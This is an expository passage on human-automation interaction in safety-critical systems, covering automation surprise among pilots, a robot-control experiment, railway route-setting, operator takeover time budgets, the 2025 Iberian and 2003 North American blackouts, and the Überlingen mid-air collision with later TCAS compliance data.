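### How often pilots are surprised

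De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. The typical respondent made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise every 110 flights. In 90 per cent of cases the aircraft never entered an undesired state, and only one case involved damage. On these figures, a pilot could expect an event serious enough to report about once every three years.

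De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to compare two explanations. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that reliable automation makes people complacent, so they check it less and lose awareness of the situation. Rankin, Woltjer and Field described surprise as part of ordinary sense-making, in which people fit what they see into their current picture of events and revise that picture when the mismatch grows too large. The first explanation suggests making operators more resistant to complacency, while the second suggests preparing them for ambiguous situations and making the automation easier to understand.

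The survey asked pilots to recall the last time they had said something like "What is it doing now?" Of the 180 who described a surprise, 59 per cent said it had not changed their trust in the automation, whereas the complacency account predicts a considerable fall. Of those who said how the problem was discovered, 89 per cent had noticed it themselves, 7 per cent had learned of it from an alerting system and 5 per cent from the other pilot. Relatively few pilots blamed excessive trust or lost awareness. De Boer and Dekker took all three findings as support for sense-making.

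The evidence is limited because asking pilots about the last time they exclaimed at the automation misses surprises that nobody noticed. The stable trust is also ambiguous because a pilot who already expects a few surprises a year has no reason to lose trust over one more.

Pilots could name several causes for each event, and they gave 315 for the 180 events. The paper's figures of 12 per cent for excessive trust and 8 per cent for lost awareness are shares of those 315 causes. As shares of the events, they are 21 and 14 per cent. Lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems scored 19 per cent, apparently as a share of events, so excessive trust was slightly more common. When pilots were asked about surprises in general, lack of knowledge scored only slightly higher than excessive trust, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

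By far the most common answer, given for 63 per cent of the events, was "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker inferred that the pilots had misunderstood working systems, because certified aircraft systems seldom fail. They may well be right, but their conclusion depends heavily on this inference, and they had no record of what the equipment had done.

### A robot that drove itself home

*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment designed to surprise its participants. At ISAE, a French aerospace institute, 13 staff with experience of operating robots each drove a ground robot that was out of their sight, relying on the view from its camera. They had to bring it within 1.5 metres of a metal target and compare the messages written on the target's two sides. Moving the joystick gave the participant control, and in the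 robot's "supervised" mode, releasing it returned control to the automation.

While a participant was manoeuvring near the target, the experimenters sent a low-battery signal. The robot went into supervised mode and headed for base whenever the participant let go of the joystick. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange with a "low battery" message, the new mode flashed twice, and the mission display changed to "back to base". All the participants knew that the correct response was to let the robot leave, because they had practised the event once in training just beforehand.

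Nine of the 13 kept driving the robot back to the target. Psychologists call this perseveration, continuing an activity after the reason for it has gone. The robot's behaviour surprised the nine, but they said afterwards that they had noticed none of the three changes, although they had 50 seconds to do so. An eye tracker and a heart monitor recorded how the two groups differed during the conflict.

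| Measure | The nine who persisted | The four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the battery icon | None | All four |
| Share of viewing time spent on the camera picture | 95% | 82% |
| Areas looked at, on average (out of nine) | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level | 17 beats a minute | 3 beats a minute |

Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict caused stress and narrowed the participants' attention. But no comparison group did the same task without a conflict, and the nine had been watching the camera picture more than the other four before the battery signal. Narrow attention may therefore have been as much a cause of the conflict as a result of it. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, describe a vicious circle that allows for both, in which an unexpected change leads to a conflict, the conflict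 absorbs the operator's attention, and the operator then misses the information that would explain the change. Dehais and colleagues acknowledge that thirteen people and one type of failure are too few to settle the question.

The participants in the experiment had learned the rule and practised it minutes earlier, but they could not apply it because they did not see that the battery was low. This differs from the survey of Dutch pilots, which seemed to show that surprises come mainly from not understanding the automation. A warning in the camera picture, where the participants were already looking, would probably have helped them more than further instruction.

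The joystick made things worse because either side could take control from the other at any moment, and Tessier and Dehais warn that this back-and-forth can go on indefinitely. The robot obeyed each time a participant pushed the stick, which made its next departure look like a glitch to correct. If the robot had refused the command even once, the participant might have looked for a reason.

Dehais and colleagues doubt that more alarms would help people who are already ignoring alarms. They propose briefly replacing the picture the operator is staring at with an explanation, and report that this worked with pilots. The idea is riskier in a control room because it removes process information at a tense moment and relies on the software to judge correctly that the operator, rather than the software itself, is mistaken.

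### Railway signallers and Automatic Route Setting

British railway signallers have worked for decades with automation they cannot fully predict. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decide which of several late trains should go first. Its use is still spreading, and Rail UK reports that the control centre at Three Bridges, south of London, began using it in December 2022.

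ARS does not show which route it will set next. To avoid a surprise, a signaller who expects a poor choice can set a different route first or switch ARS off for one section of track. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) reports that signallers rarely turn ARS off completely but often intervene in these ways. When most attentive, they sat upright with a hand on the trackerball, staring at one spot on the screen and waiting for the right moment to intervene.

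Automation can also surprise people who don't operate it. Modern Railways' *Informed Sources* reports that the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail collision heard how ARS could cause difficulties for drivers at London Paddington by sending them over unexpected routes. Signallers had also complained that it did not do what they would have done.

Balfe and colleagues watched experienced signallers at four centres for 90 minutes, recorded how they spent the time, and compared this with their answers to a questionnaire about trust. Laboratory studies usually find that trust depends most on how reliable and competent the automation is, but among these signallers the strongest factor was how well they understood it. One likely reason is that signalling equipment has to be very reliable, so signallers differ little in how reliable they think it is. The comparison can't establish cause. Signallers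 who understand Automatic Route Setting (ARS) poorly may intervene more, but those who intervene often may also get fewer chances to see what it would have done.

Unpredictable automation may still be worth having. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested expert rail signallers on a simulator at three levels of automation. At the lowest level, signallers set every route by hand. At the middle level, trains followed a preset path until the signaller cancelled it. The highest level was Automatic Route Setting (ARS). Signallers reported less workload as the level rose, even when trains were disrupted, and their performance varied least with ARS. This partly conflicts with the group's earlier research, in which ARS did not reduce signallers' workload during disruption and gave them the extra mental work of anticipating what it would do.

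The middle level of automation gave much of the benefit and is far easier to predict, because a train always takes the preset path. For an operator working alongside the automation, that predictability may matter more than a better choice of route.

Railways can tolerate some surprises because a separate system, the interlocking, prevents both signallers and ARS from setting conflicting routes. A strange decision by ARS will usually delay trains by minutes. A chemical plant also has protection systems, but they may enforce only the limits that somebody thought of, and an automatic shutdown can itself be expensive.

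### Turbine operators and alarms

Andersson (2010), in *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems*, studied turbine operators at Swedish nuclear plants through interviews and simulator sessions. Their automatic system can start a turbine in manual, step-by-step or fully automatic mode. Andersson describes how the operators' understanding of the system can differ from what it is doing, and attributes this partly to the system's usability, not just its level of automation. He also draws on a comparison of two dialysis machines, which concluded that usability matters more as the level of automation rises. Interviews and simulator sessions are good for showing how a mismatch arises, but are weaker evidence of how often it happens on an ordinary shift.

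Plants rely on alarms to reveal such mismatches, but most alarms monitor the process, not the automation. The tank leaked for 78 minutes without setting off an alarm because nobody had put one on the valve's position. However, an alarm for every mode change would add to the kind of flood that the Three Mile Island operators faced. Woods and Sarter point out that operators need more information and must pay more attention as trouble in the process grows, so a display that is hard to interpret takes the most effort when they are already busiest.

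Operators may also overlook a warning when the only sign is that something disappears from the display. In the simulator study with 20 pilots, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, which removed its indication from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. A frozen reading, like the one at Buncefield, is even harder to spot because nothing on the screen disappears.

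### Does "surprise" explain anything?

De Boer and Dekker argue that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" explain nothing and merely blame the operator. The reasoning is often circular. An investigator says that an operator missed a mode change because of lost awareness, but the only evidence for the lost awareness is the missed mode change.

The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the term "automation surprise", which names an outcome. An accident report that gives automation surprise as the cause has not explained the accident. A faulty mental model is no explanation either if the only evidence for it is that a pilot reported a malfunction and the researchers think there was none.

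Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the supposed cause separately from the outcome, preferably before it. For example, the question about the abandoned take-off exposed a gap in pilots' knowledge before it could do any harm. The eye tracker recorded where the robot's drivers were looking, independently of what they later said about their awareness.

In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected behaviour by aircraft automation. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19 to 86 per cent across the cases. Pilots understood less as the automation became more complex, but their flying experience, experience with automation and source of training made no difference. This suggests that the surprises come mainly from the automation's design rather than from poorly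 prepared pilots, since experience should otherwise have helped. The results also show which parts of the design most pilots cannot explain.

"Surprise" is a useful name for the event that needs explaining. The explanation has to be specific enough to act on, so it should include which mode changed, what the display showed, and what the operator believed the next command would do.

### From cockpit to control room

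Automation surprise requires only automation with several modes and weak feedback, both of which are common in control rooms. The misleading relief-valve light at Three Mile Island was an example of weak feedback. Woods and Sarter found the same patterns of surprise among doctors using computer-based equipment in critical care.

These numbers do not carry over to plants. The figure of three surprises a year comes from pilots who make hundreds of flights, each with many mode changes, in certified aircraft. A plant operator may be responsible for hundreds of control loops but go weeks without changing the mode of most of them. De Boer and Dekker's reading of "malfunction" is also a poor guide for plants, where old valves stick and gauges drift, so an operator who suspects a fault will often be right.

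A pilot usually sees the result of a wrong mode within seconds or minutes, but in a slow process the result may take hours to appear. By then, the operator who changed the mode may have gone home. The next shift has more time to correct the error than a pilot would, but has to work out what happened without having seen the mode change. A record of who or what last changed each mode may help them more than another alarm.

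Pilots can also respond to a surprise by switching off the automation, which is often impractical for control room operators. One airline training manager told Woods and Sarter that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off". An operator can switch off a single controller on a tank, but switching off ARS during a disruption leaves the signaller to set every route in the area by hand when that is especially hard to do.

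## Taking over in the time available

A signaller who switches off ARS during a disruption has to work out where every train is while the trains keep moving. Every takeover from automation has this difficulty to some degree, because the process keeps changing while the operator catches up, and after a certain point nothing the operator does will help.

### The time budget

An operator can take over successfully only if

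detection + diagnosis + decision + action + process response < time available

Detection is the time from the start of the trouble until the operator notices it. Diagnosis is the time spent working out what is wrong, decision is the time spent choosing a remedy, and action is the time needed to carry it out. The process response is the delay before the remedy takes effect. The time available runs from the start of the trouble until the damage happens.

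Suppose the inlet valve of a tank sticks fully open, the high-level switch is out of order, and the level rises from 60 per cent by 3 points a minute. The tank will start to overflow after 13 minutes and 20 seconds. An alarm sounds at 80 per cent, after 6 minutes and 40 seconds. The operator takes two minutes to establish that the valve has stuck and one to decide to send a technician, who needs three minutes to reach a hand valve further up the pipe and close it. Liquid already in the pipe runs into the tank for another minute. The flow therefore stops after 13 minutes and 40 seconds, 20 seconds after the tank starts to overflow.

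Setting the alarm at 75 per cent would save 1 minute and 40 seconds, leaving 80 seconds to spare. That margin is still small, because a diagnosis that takes two minutes on average will sometimes take five, and at Three Mile Island the diagnosis took more than two hours.

Good preparation can remove some steps from the time budget. An operator who is allowed to shut a plant down at the first sign of trouble doesn't have to diagnose it first. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants adopted emergency procedures based on symptoms such as falling pressure, so that operators could keep the core cooled before they knew which part had failed. The time budget also applies to a veto window, in which automation will act unless the operator cancels in time.

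### Lost practice and lost awareness

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* explains why automation tends to increase the time an operator needs to take over. Designers leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch a process that seldom goes wrong, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore take longer to detect a problem, as they also do when they keep working on another task that has absorbed them.

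Operators who are out of practice take longer to complete the action because they overshoot and have to correct again. A practised operator brings a drifting level back with one or two changes. An operator who corrects by 1.2 times the error each round, as in the earlier tank example, brings a level that is 10 cm low to within 1 cm of the target in two rounds. Correcting by 1.8 times the error takes eleven rounds, which adds nine minutes if each round takes a minute.

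Diagnosis suffers because an operator needs to know what the plant has been doing recently as well as how it works. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has just been called to the desk by an alarm has to learn the state of the process while the trouble gets worse.

Researchers call the resulting handicap the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) attribute it to complacency and declining vigilance, and relate it to the ordinary way people's minds wander from a task.

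Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested another explanation, that people understand a situation less well when they only watch someone or something else handle it. Their participants chose routes in a car navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. At the five levels of automation, the system gave no help, gave advice, made choices for the participant to approve, made choices that the participant could veto, or chose alone. Then the system failed, and the participants had to choose for themselves.

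People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after it failed than people who had been choosing routes themselves. They knew the basic facts about as well but were worse at understanding what those facts meant. Intermediate levels of automation, which left people some part in the choice, did less harm. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive thinking was the most likely cause.

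The participants had no time to lose a skill, so the experiment shows a handicap separate from the gradual loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. An operator who had just finished training could still be slow to take over after a quiet night. But choosing a route is far simpler than stabilising a plant, and designers cannot use the experiment to decide how many minutes to allow.

Both problems may grow in new nuclear plants. Morrow and Hughes Green, psychologists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, expect advanced reactors to give operators long periods with little to do and then sudden bursts of demanding work (*The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, 2026). They say this pattern already exists in today's plants.

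### The Iberian blackout, 2025

Operators can also run out of time when they are alert and busy. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. In March 2026, an expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, which describes Europe's first blackout from excessive voltage. AI played no part in the blackout. The panel found that voltage control failed because of many interacting causes.

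Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, and shunt reactors, which are large coils, absorb it, so connecting one lowers the voltage.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | Voltage begins to vary significantly |
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage swing back and forth about 0.6 times a second |
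| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing develops between distant parts of the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise in many places |
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada producing 355 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW begins to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
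| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France and Morocco are lost |

The operators dealt with both oscillations by cutting exports to France and connecting 11 power lines within Spain, which tied the grid together more tightly. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the damping of the first oscillation, a measure of how quickly it dies away, rose from near zero to about 6 per cent, and the damping of the second rose to about 4 per cent.

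These measures also raised the voltage, because the extra lines produced reactive power and the lower exports left the lines more lightly loaded. The voltage was still within its permitted range at that point, so the operators' choice was not obviously a bad one. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, concludes that grid operators should check their established procedures for such side effects.

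The voltage had dipped at times during the oscillations, so the operators had disconnected shunt reactors to raise it. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected. The other 42 per cent could have helped lower the voltage, but an operator had to connect each reactor by hand.

The voltage rise left operators 57 seconds before the first large disconnection, of plants near Granada, and 81 seconds before the loss of the AC lines. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, reports that operators carried out more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and changed two settings on high-voltage direct-current links, an average of one action every 25 seconds. At that pace they could have completed two actions before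 the first disconnection, if they had needed no time to notice the rise and decide what to do.

The operators would also have had trouble detecting the danger. Just before the Granada disconnection, the voltage on the main grid there was 417.9 kV, below Spain's limit of 435 kV and even the stricter 420 kV used elsewhere in Europe. But protection relays at power plants may measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be too high even when the voltage on the grid's side appears normal.

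After that, each disconnection made the next more likely. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, explain that the plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, which stayed on the grid when they disconnected. (Reactive power is measured in MVAr, as ordinary power is in megawatts.) Many wind and solar plants had already made matters worse because they followed a rule that tied the reactive power they absorbed to their output. When they cut output by about 500 MW, they absorbed roughly 100 MVAr less, just as the grid needed them to absorb more.

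The panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Better training could not have changed this, because only automatic control by generators and certain power-electronic equipment could have limited the voltage rise.

### When did the clock start?

The operators had more time to act if we count from 10:30, when the voltage began to vary significantly, and some remedies needed that extra time. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that the fastest thermal power station available needed about 90 minutes to warm up and started only minutes before the collapse. If the operators had called for it at 10:30, it would have been ready at about noon. Calling for it at the first oscillation, at 12:03, would have been too late.

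EPRI notes that the operators did not move the grid into a more cautious state after the high voltages around 10:30. It also asks why they did not start hydroelectric plants, which are quicker to start. In recorded calls, the operators said that the south lacked plants able to control voltage and mentioned the market's practice of using the cheapest plants first as an obstacle to getting more. The recordings do not show whether the operators thought they had the authority to depart from that practice.

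Red Eléctrica (2026), the company that runs the Spanish grid, insists that it "did not fail". It says all the analyses showed the grid meeting its security criteria, and it blames power plants that disconnected wrongly or absorbed too little reactive power. Neither account is disinterested, since Red Eléctrica is defending its own conduct and two owners of Spanish power plants, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review.

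The two accounts can be reconciled. The security criteria required the grid to survive any single failure, but Red Eléctrica counts at least nine wrongful disconnections. A grid can meet those criteria and still be close to collapse, so the operators may have had two hours to act without any clear sign that they needed to.

Acting so quickly may also have kept the operators from seeing the danger. Software that checks a grid's security typically runs every five to fifteen minutes. With an action every 25 seconds, operators would make 12 changes between one five-minute check and the next, so the latest results would be out of date. EPRI could not establish which tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed.

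### Automatic switching

Accounts differ on how firm the panel's advice on shunt reactors was. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports a recommendation that grid operators switch them automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a more cautious call for a detailed analysis of the options and a common European approach "where appropriate". The Spanish regulator, CNMC, also wants a cost-benefit analysis first, and says in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) that grid operators must adapt their use of such equipment to more variable voltages.

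Automatic switching is an established technique. According to EPRI, the French grid operator uses it for about half of its reactors and similar equipment. In 2022 in Sweden, 35 such devices switched themselves in quick succession after a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. Automatic switching needs careful design because devices that respond to the same voltage can overcorrect, just as an operator and a controller can when both correct the same tank level.

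Reactors switch in steps, so the panel also wanted generators to adjust their reactive power continuously as the voltage changes. Spain had begun revising its rules for this in 2021 but approved the revision only in June 2025, two months after the blackout. Acosta (2026) reports in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* that by late October 2026, 15 GW of renewable plants had qualified to help control voltage, out of 32.5 GW that could do so.

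### The 2003 North American blackout

Taking over faster would have done little to help the operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, on 14 August 2003, because they did not know that anything was wrong. According to the final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), their alarm software stopped working at 14:14 without warning. Three major power lines failed over the next hour and a half. No alarms appeared, and the operators took this to mean that the grid was healthy.

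Neighbouring grid operators telephoned about problems on FirstEnergy's lines, but their reports did not match what FirstEnergy's operators saw on their screens. The company's computer staff restarted the alarm servers after they failed, but did not tell the control room or check with it that the alarms were working again.

The operators began to realise that they could not trust their system only at about 15:42, 88 minutes after the alarms failed. The uncontrolled cascade began at 16:06 and cut off power to about 50 million people. The Task Force thought that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then might have prevented it. The operators had roughly 24 minutes to do this, which might have been enough if they had understood the situation at once.

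The remedy for Ohio was an independent check that the alarms were working, such as a regular test signal that sets off a separate warning if it stops. In Spain, even a perfect alarm at 12:32 would have left the operators less than a minute to respond.

### Giving automation the first half hour

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with this by deciding in advance how much time an operator must have. The German standard KTA 3501 requires a reactor's protection system to handle the accidents it was designed for without any operator action for the first 30 minutes. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, but designers elsewhere have used similar periods.

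Under the German rule, operators do not have to act in the first thirty minutes. That period is a design margin, not a measurement of how long diagnosis takes. The crew at Three Mile Island needed far longer, though their emergency pumps could have kept up with the leak if left alone. The rule alone does not stop operators from acting wrongly during the thirty minutes.

The NRC's approach is to compare the time operators have with the time they need. Its *Crediting Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* applies when a plant relies on people as a backup in case a software fault disables its digital protection system. The applicant calculates the time available from the physics of the accident, estimates the time required by going through the operators' tasks, and tests the estimate with real crews in a simulator. If the margin is less than 30 minutes, NRC staff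 examine the case more closely. A plant that allows 40 minutes for a task that takes crews 15 has a margin of 25 minutes, so it would get this extra scrutiny.

The simulator test is the most valuable part of this, since designers can easily persuade themselves that an operator will notice an alarm at once. But a crew in a simulator expects something to go wrong, and will probably respond more slowly on an uneventful night shift.

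In 2026 the NRC finished 10 CFR Part 53, a set of rules for licensing advanced reactors. The rules distinguish plants by whether they need operators to act in an accident. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can bring an event to a safe end by itself, while an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" needs its operators to act. As Morrow and Hughes Green explain, the category largely determines how much human factors work the applicant must do and how closely the NRC will examine it.

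It is sensible to settle this question early, because the hardest plants to operate lie between the two extremes. Operators who can only press a shutdown button have a simple job. Morrow and Hughes Green see quite different problems in a highly autonomous plant whose operators may still have to step in when something unforeseen happens. Those operators need to understand what the automation is doing and what its limits are, although they rarely have to use that knowledge.

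### Does more automation make takeover harder?

All these answers give more of the work to machines, so operators get even less practice. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, might need the largest investment in training operators.

Experiments give the objection some support. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found that more automation improved performance while the automation worked, but worsened it when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* cites these results as showing that automation harms performance overall, which is a broader claim than they support.

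Automation can leave operators out of practice. Whether it is still worthwhile depends on if it gives them more time to intervene or only makes their interventions rarer. Suppose a fault must be dealt with within 10 minutes, and a practised operator needs 8 minutes but an unpractised one needs 16. If new automation holds the plant steady for 30 minutes, even the unpractised operator has 14 minutes to spare. If it instead handles nine faults out of ten and passes on the tenth with the same 10-minute limit, the operator, now out of practice, will run out of time on a fault they could once have handled.

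Some automation is worse than either, because it uses up the operator's time, like the controller that hid a growing leak for 78 minutes.

The objection is weak for shunt reactors, since no amount of practice would let a person diagnose and correct a voltage rise in the 24 seconds between the first large disconnection and the loss of the AC lines. It matters more for slower decisions, such as when to start another power station, because experience helps and operators have time to use it. These decisions are good candidates for leaving with operators, with software to analyse the options.

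Bainbridge suggested that operators keep in practice by controlling the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or by using a simulator if that was impossible. Nuclear operators train on simulators that must meet international standards. EPRI notes that Europe's grid operators have no common requirement of this kind and that some train only on the job. Many of their simulators cannot reproduce the fast changes that modern grids go through, so crews could not have used them to rehearse the events of April 2025.

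A self-reliant plant can run without its operators taking over only in events that its designers analysed. On 28 April, automatic defence plans in Spain and Portugal worked as intended, disconnecting customers to make up for lost generation. But the plans were built for a shortage of power, and the grid was collapsing from high voltage, which disconnecting customers tends to raise. When designers have missed a threat, the plant depends on operators who have had little practice at taking over and none with the event they face.

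## Accidents caused by unclear authority

An operator with enough time, practice and information can still fail if nobody has settled whose decision counts. Two people, or a person and a machine, may each have the right to give an order, with no firm rule for which order takes priority. Equipment may give control to someone who doesn't know they have it. A person with the right to cancel an action may be unable to reach the people carrying it out.

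### Two valid orders at Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft at 36,000 feet were flying towards the same point near Überlingen, on the German shore of Lake Constance. A Tupolev 154 was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo to Brussels. A single controller was responsible for both, working from Zurich because Germany had delegated that airspace to Switzerland.

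Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which report their altitude, and recalculates every second how long remains until each aircraft comes closest. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew of traffic when 48 seconds remain. If the danger persists, it issues an order, known as a resolution advisory, at 35 seconds. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), the software first chooses a direction, up or down, and then projects the result of each possible manoeuvre in that direction, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

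Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height, and both crews respond with the delay and acceleration used in the software's calculations. After five seconds, one pilot accelerates upward and the other downward at a quarter of the force of gravity, and 3.1 seconds later each aircraft reaches the required 1,500 feet a minute. By the end of the 35 seconds, each has moved about 710 feet, so they pass about 1,400 feet apart. If one crew goes the wrong way at the same rate, the aircraft are at the same height when they meet.

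The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, gives the sequence to the second.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend, and both aircraft start to descend |
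| 33 | A pilot in the Tupolev points out that TCAS says "climb", and the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
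| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died.

The aircraft would have avoided each other if both crews had followed the same source. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, show that they would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. If both had obeyed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed more than 1,000 feet beneath it.

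The crews had better reason to follow TCAS than the controller, because TCAS gave both crews coordinated instructions while the controller spoke to only one. His radar picture also refreshed only every 12 seconds, and the aircraft came more than four kilometres closer together in that time. He told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead on their right, but their TCAS display correctly showed it on the left.

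Authority was also unclear inside the Tupolev's cockpit. The pilot in the left seat was flying under the supervision of an instructor in the right seat. The airline's documents named the pilot on the left as pilot in command, while the Russian aviation ministry's named the instructor, and the BFU agreed with the ministry. The pilot who twice drew attention to the order to climb was sitting behind them and had no duties on that flight.

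The crew could have found written support for either choice. Their aircraft's manual listed looking out of the window and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and described TCAS as an additional instrument. Elsewhere, it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS order. The equipment's maker described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots that they must follow TCAS orders.

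The rules of ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, were also inconsistent. One document required pilots to avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS order, while another left them "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes how this ambiguity affected training, leading one airline to teach its crews to put the controller first and the other to teach its crews to put TCAS first. The Tupolev crew had also never practised with TCAS in a simulator, because the available simulators did not have it.

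### The control room in Zurich

Zurich had two controllers on duty that night, but one had gone to rest about twenty minutes before the collision. Managers had known about this practice for years and tolerated it. The remaining controller had to work at two desks with different radio frequencies because a delayed Airbus needed guidance to nearby Friedrichshafen airport.

Technicians were changing the computer system at the time. This work put the radar into a reduced mode that gave no visual warning of conflicts, and the screen did not indicate this to the controller. It also cut off the main telephone lines, and the backup line had a fault. An audible warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it. The company had assigned a manager to coordinate between the controllers and the technicians, and a system manager had also stayed on. But no directive defined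 their tasks, and the controller did not know what their roles were.

A German controller in Karlsruhe received a warning of the conflict more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. He could in theory have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but regulations required him to coordinate first with the controller responsible for the aircraft, whom he could not reach. The regulations made no exception for a broken telephone, so the only person who had seen the danger in time had no authority to act on it. The BFU could not establish whether either crew was listening to the emergency frequency.

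The rules for passing responsibility from the controller to the pilots relied on radio messages. Once a crew left their assigned altitude to follow TCAS, the controller was no longer responsible for separating them from the other aircraft affected. He was also not supposed to contradict a TCAS manoeuvre once a pilot had reported it. But the Boeing crew reported their manoeuvre 23 seconds after the TCAS order. The captain was alone at the controls at the time because the copilot had gone to the lavatory, and then Zurich's conversation with the Tupolev occupied the frequency. When the message went out, the controller was dealing with the Airbus. TCAS had no working link to the ground that could have alerted him automatically, so he did not know that he was no longer responsible for separating the two aircraft.

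### Do crews now obey TCAS?

A near-collision in Japan had exposed the same problem 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a Tokyo controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS then issued an instruction to climb, but the crew kept descending, while a nearby DC-10 descended in response to its own TCAS. The crews could see each other and avoided a collision at the last moment. The 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people. According to the FAA, the Japanese investigators had been preparing recommendations to ICAO for months and issued them a few weeks after Überlingen.

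ICAO adopted stronger rules in March 2003, and they took effect that November. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation office BAZL, states that pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control.

Many pilots still don't follow orders from TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 orders that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of European radar data covering more than nine million flight hours. *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski's magazine article on the study, counted only 38 per cent of the orders as followed and 58 per cent as either not followed or flown in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), puts the share flown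 in the opposite direction at 34 per cent.

These figures probably overstate how often pilots disobeyed. A level aircraft whose pilot responds exactly as TCAS was designed for needs 8.1 seconds to reach the required rate, so it fails a check made after eight seconds. An aircraft that is already descending when TCAS orders a climb takes longer still. Lateness explains only part of the result, because pilots were still not flying almost a third of the orders correctly after 12 seconds. FlightGlobal reports that for plain orders to climb or descend, correct responses never exceeded 30 per cent, and opposite reactions reached 22 per cent.

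Pilots report better compliance than radar data show. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airlines' association IATA, crews reported not following 15 per cent of orders and doing the opposite in 6 per cent. The most common reason for not following an order was that they could see the other aircraft. The gap between the survey and the radar data suggests that some pilots respond wrongly without realising it, though others may be reluctant to admit it.

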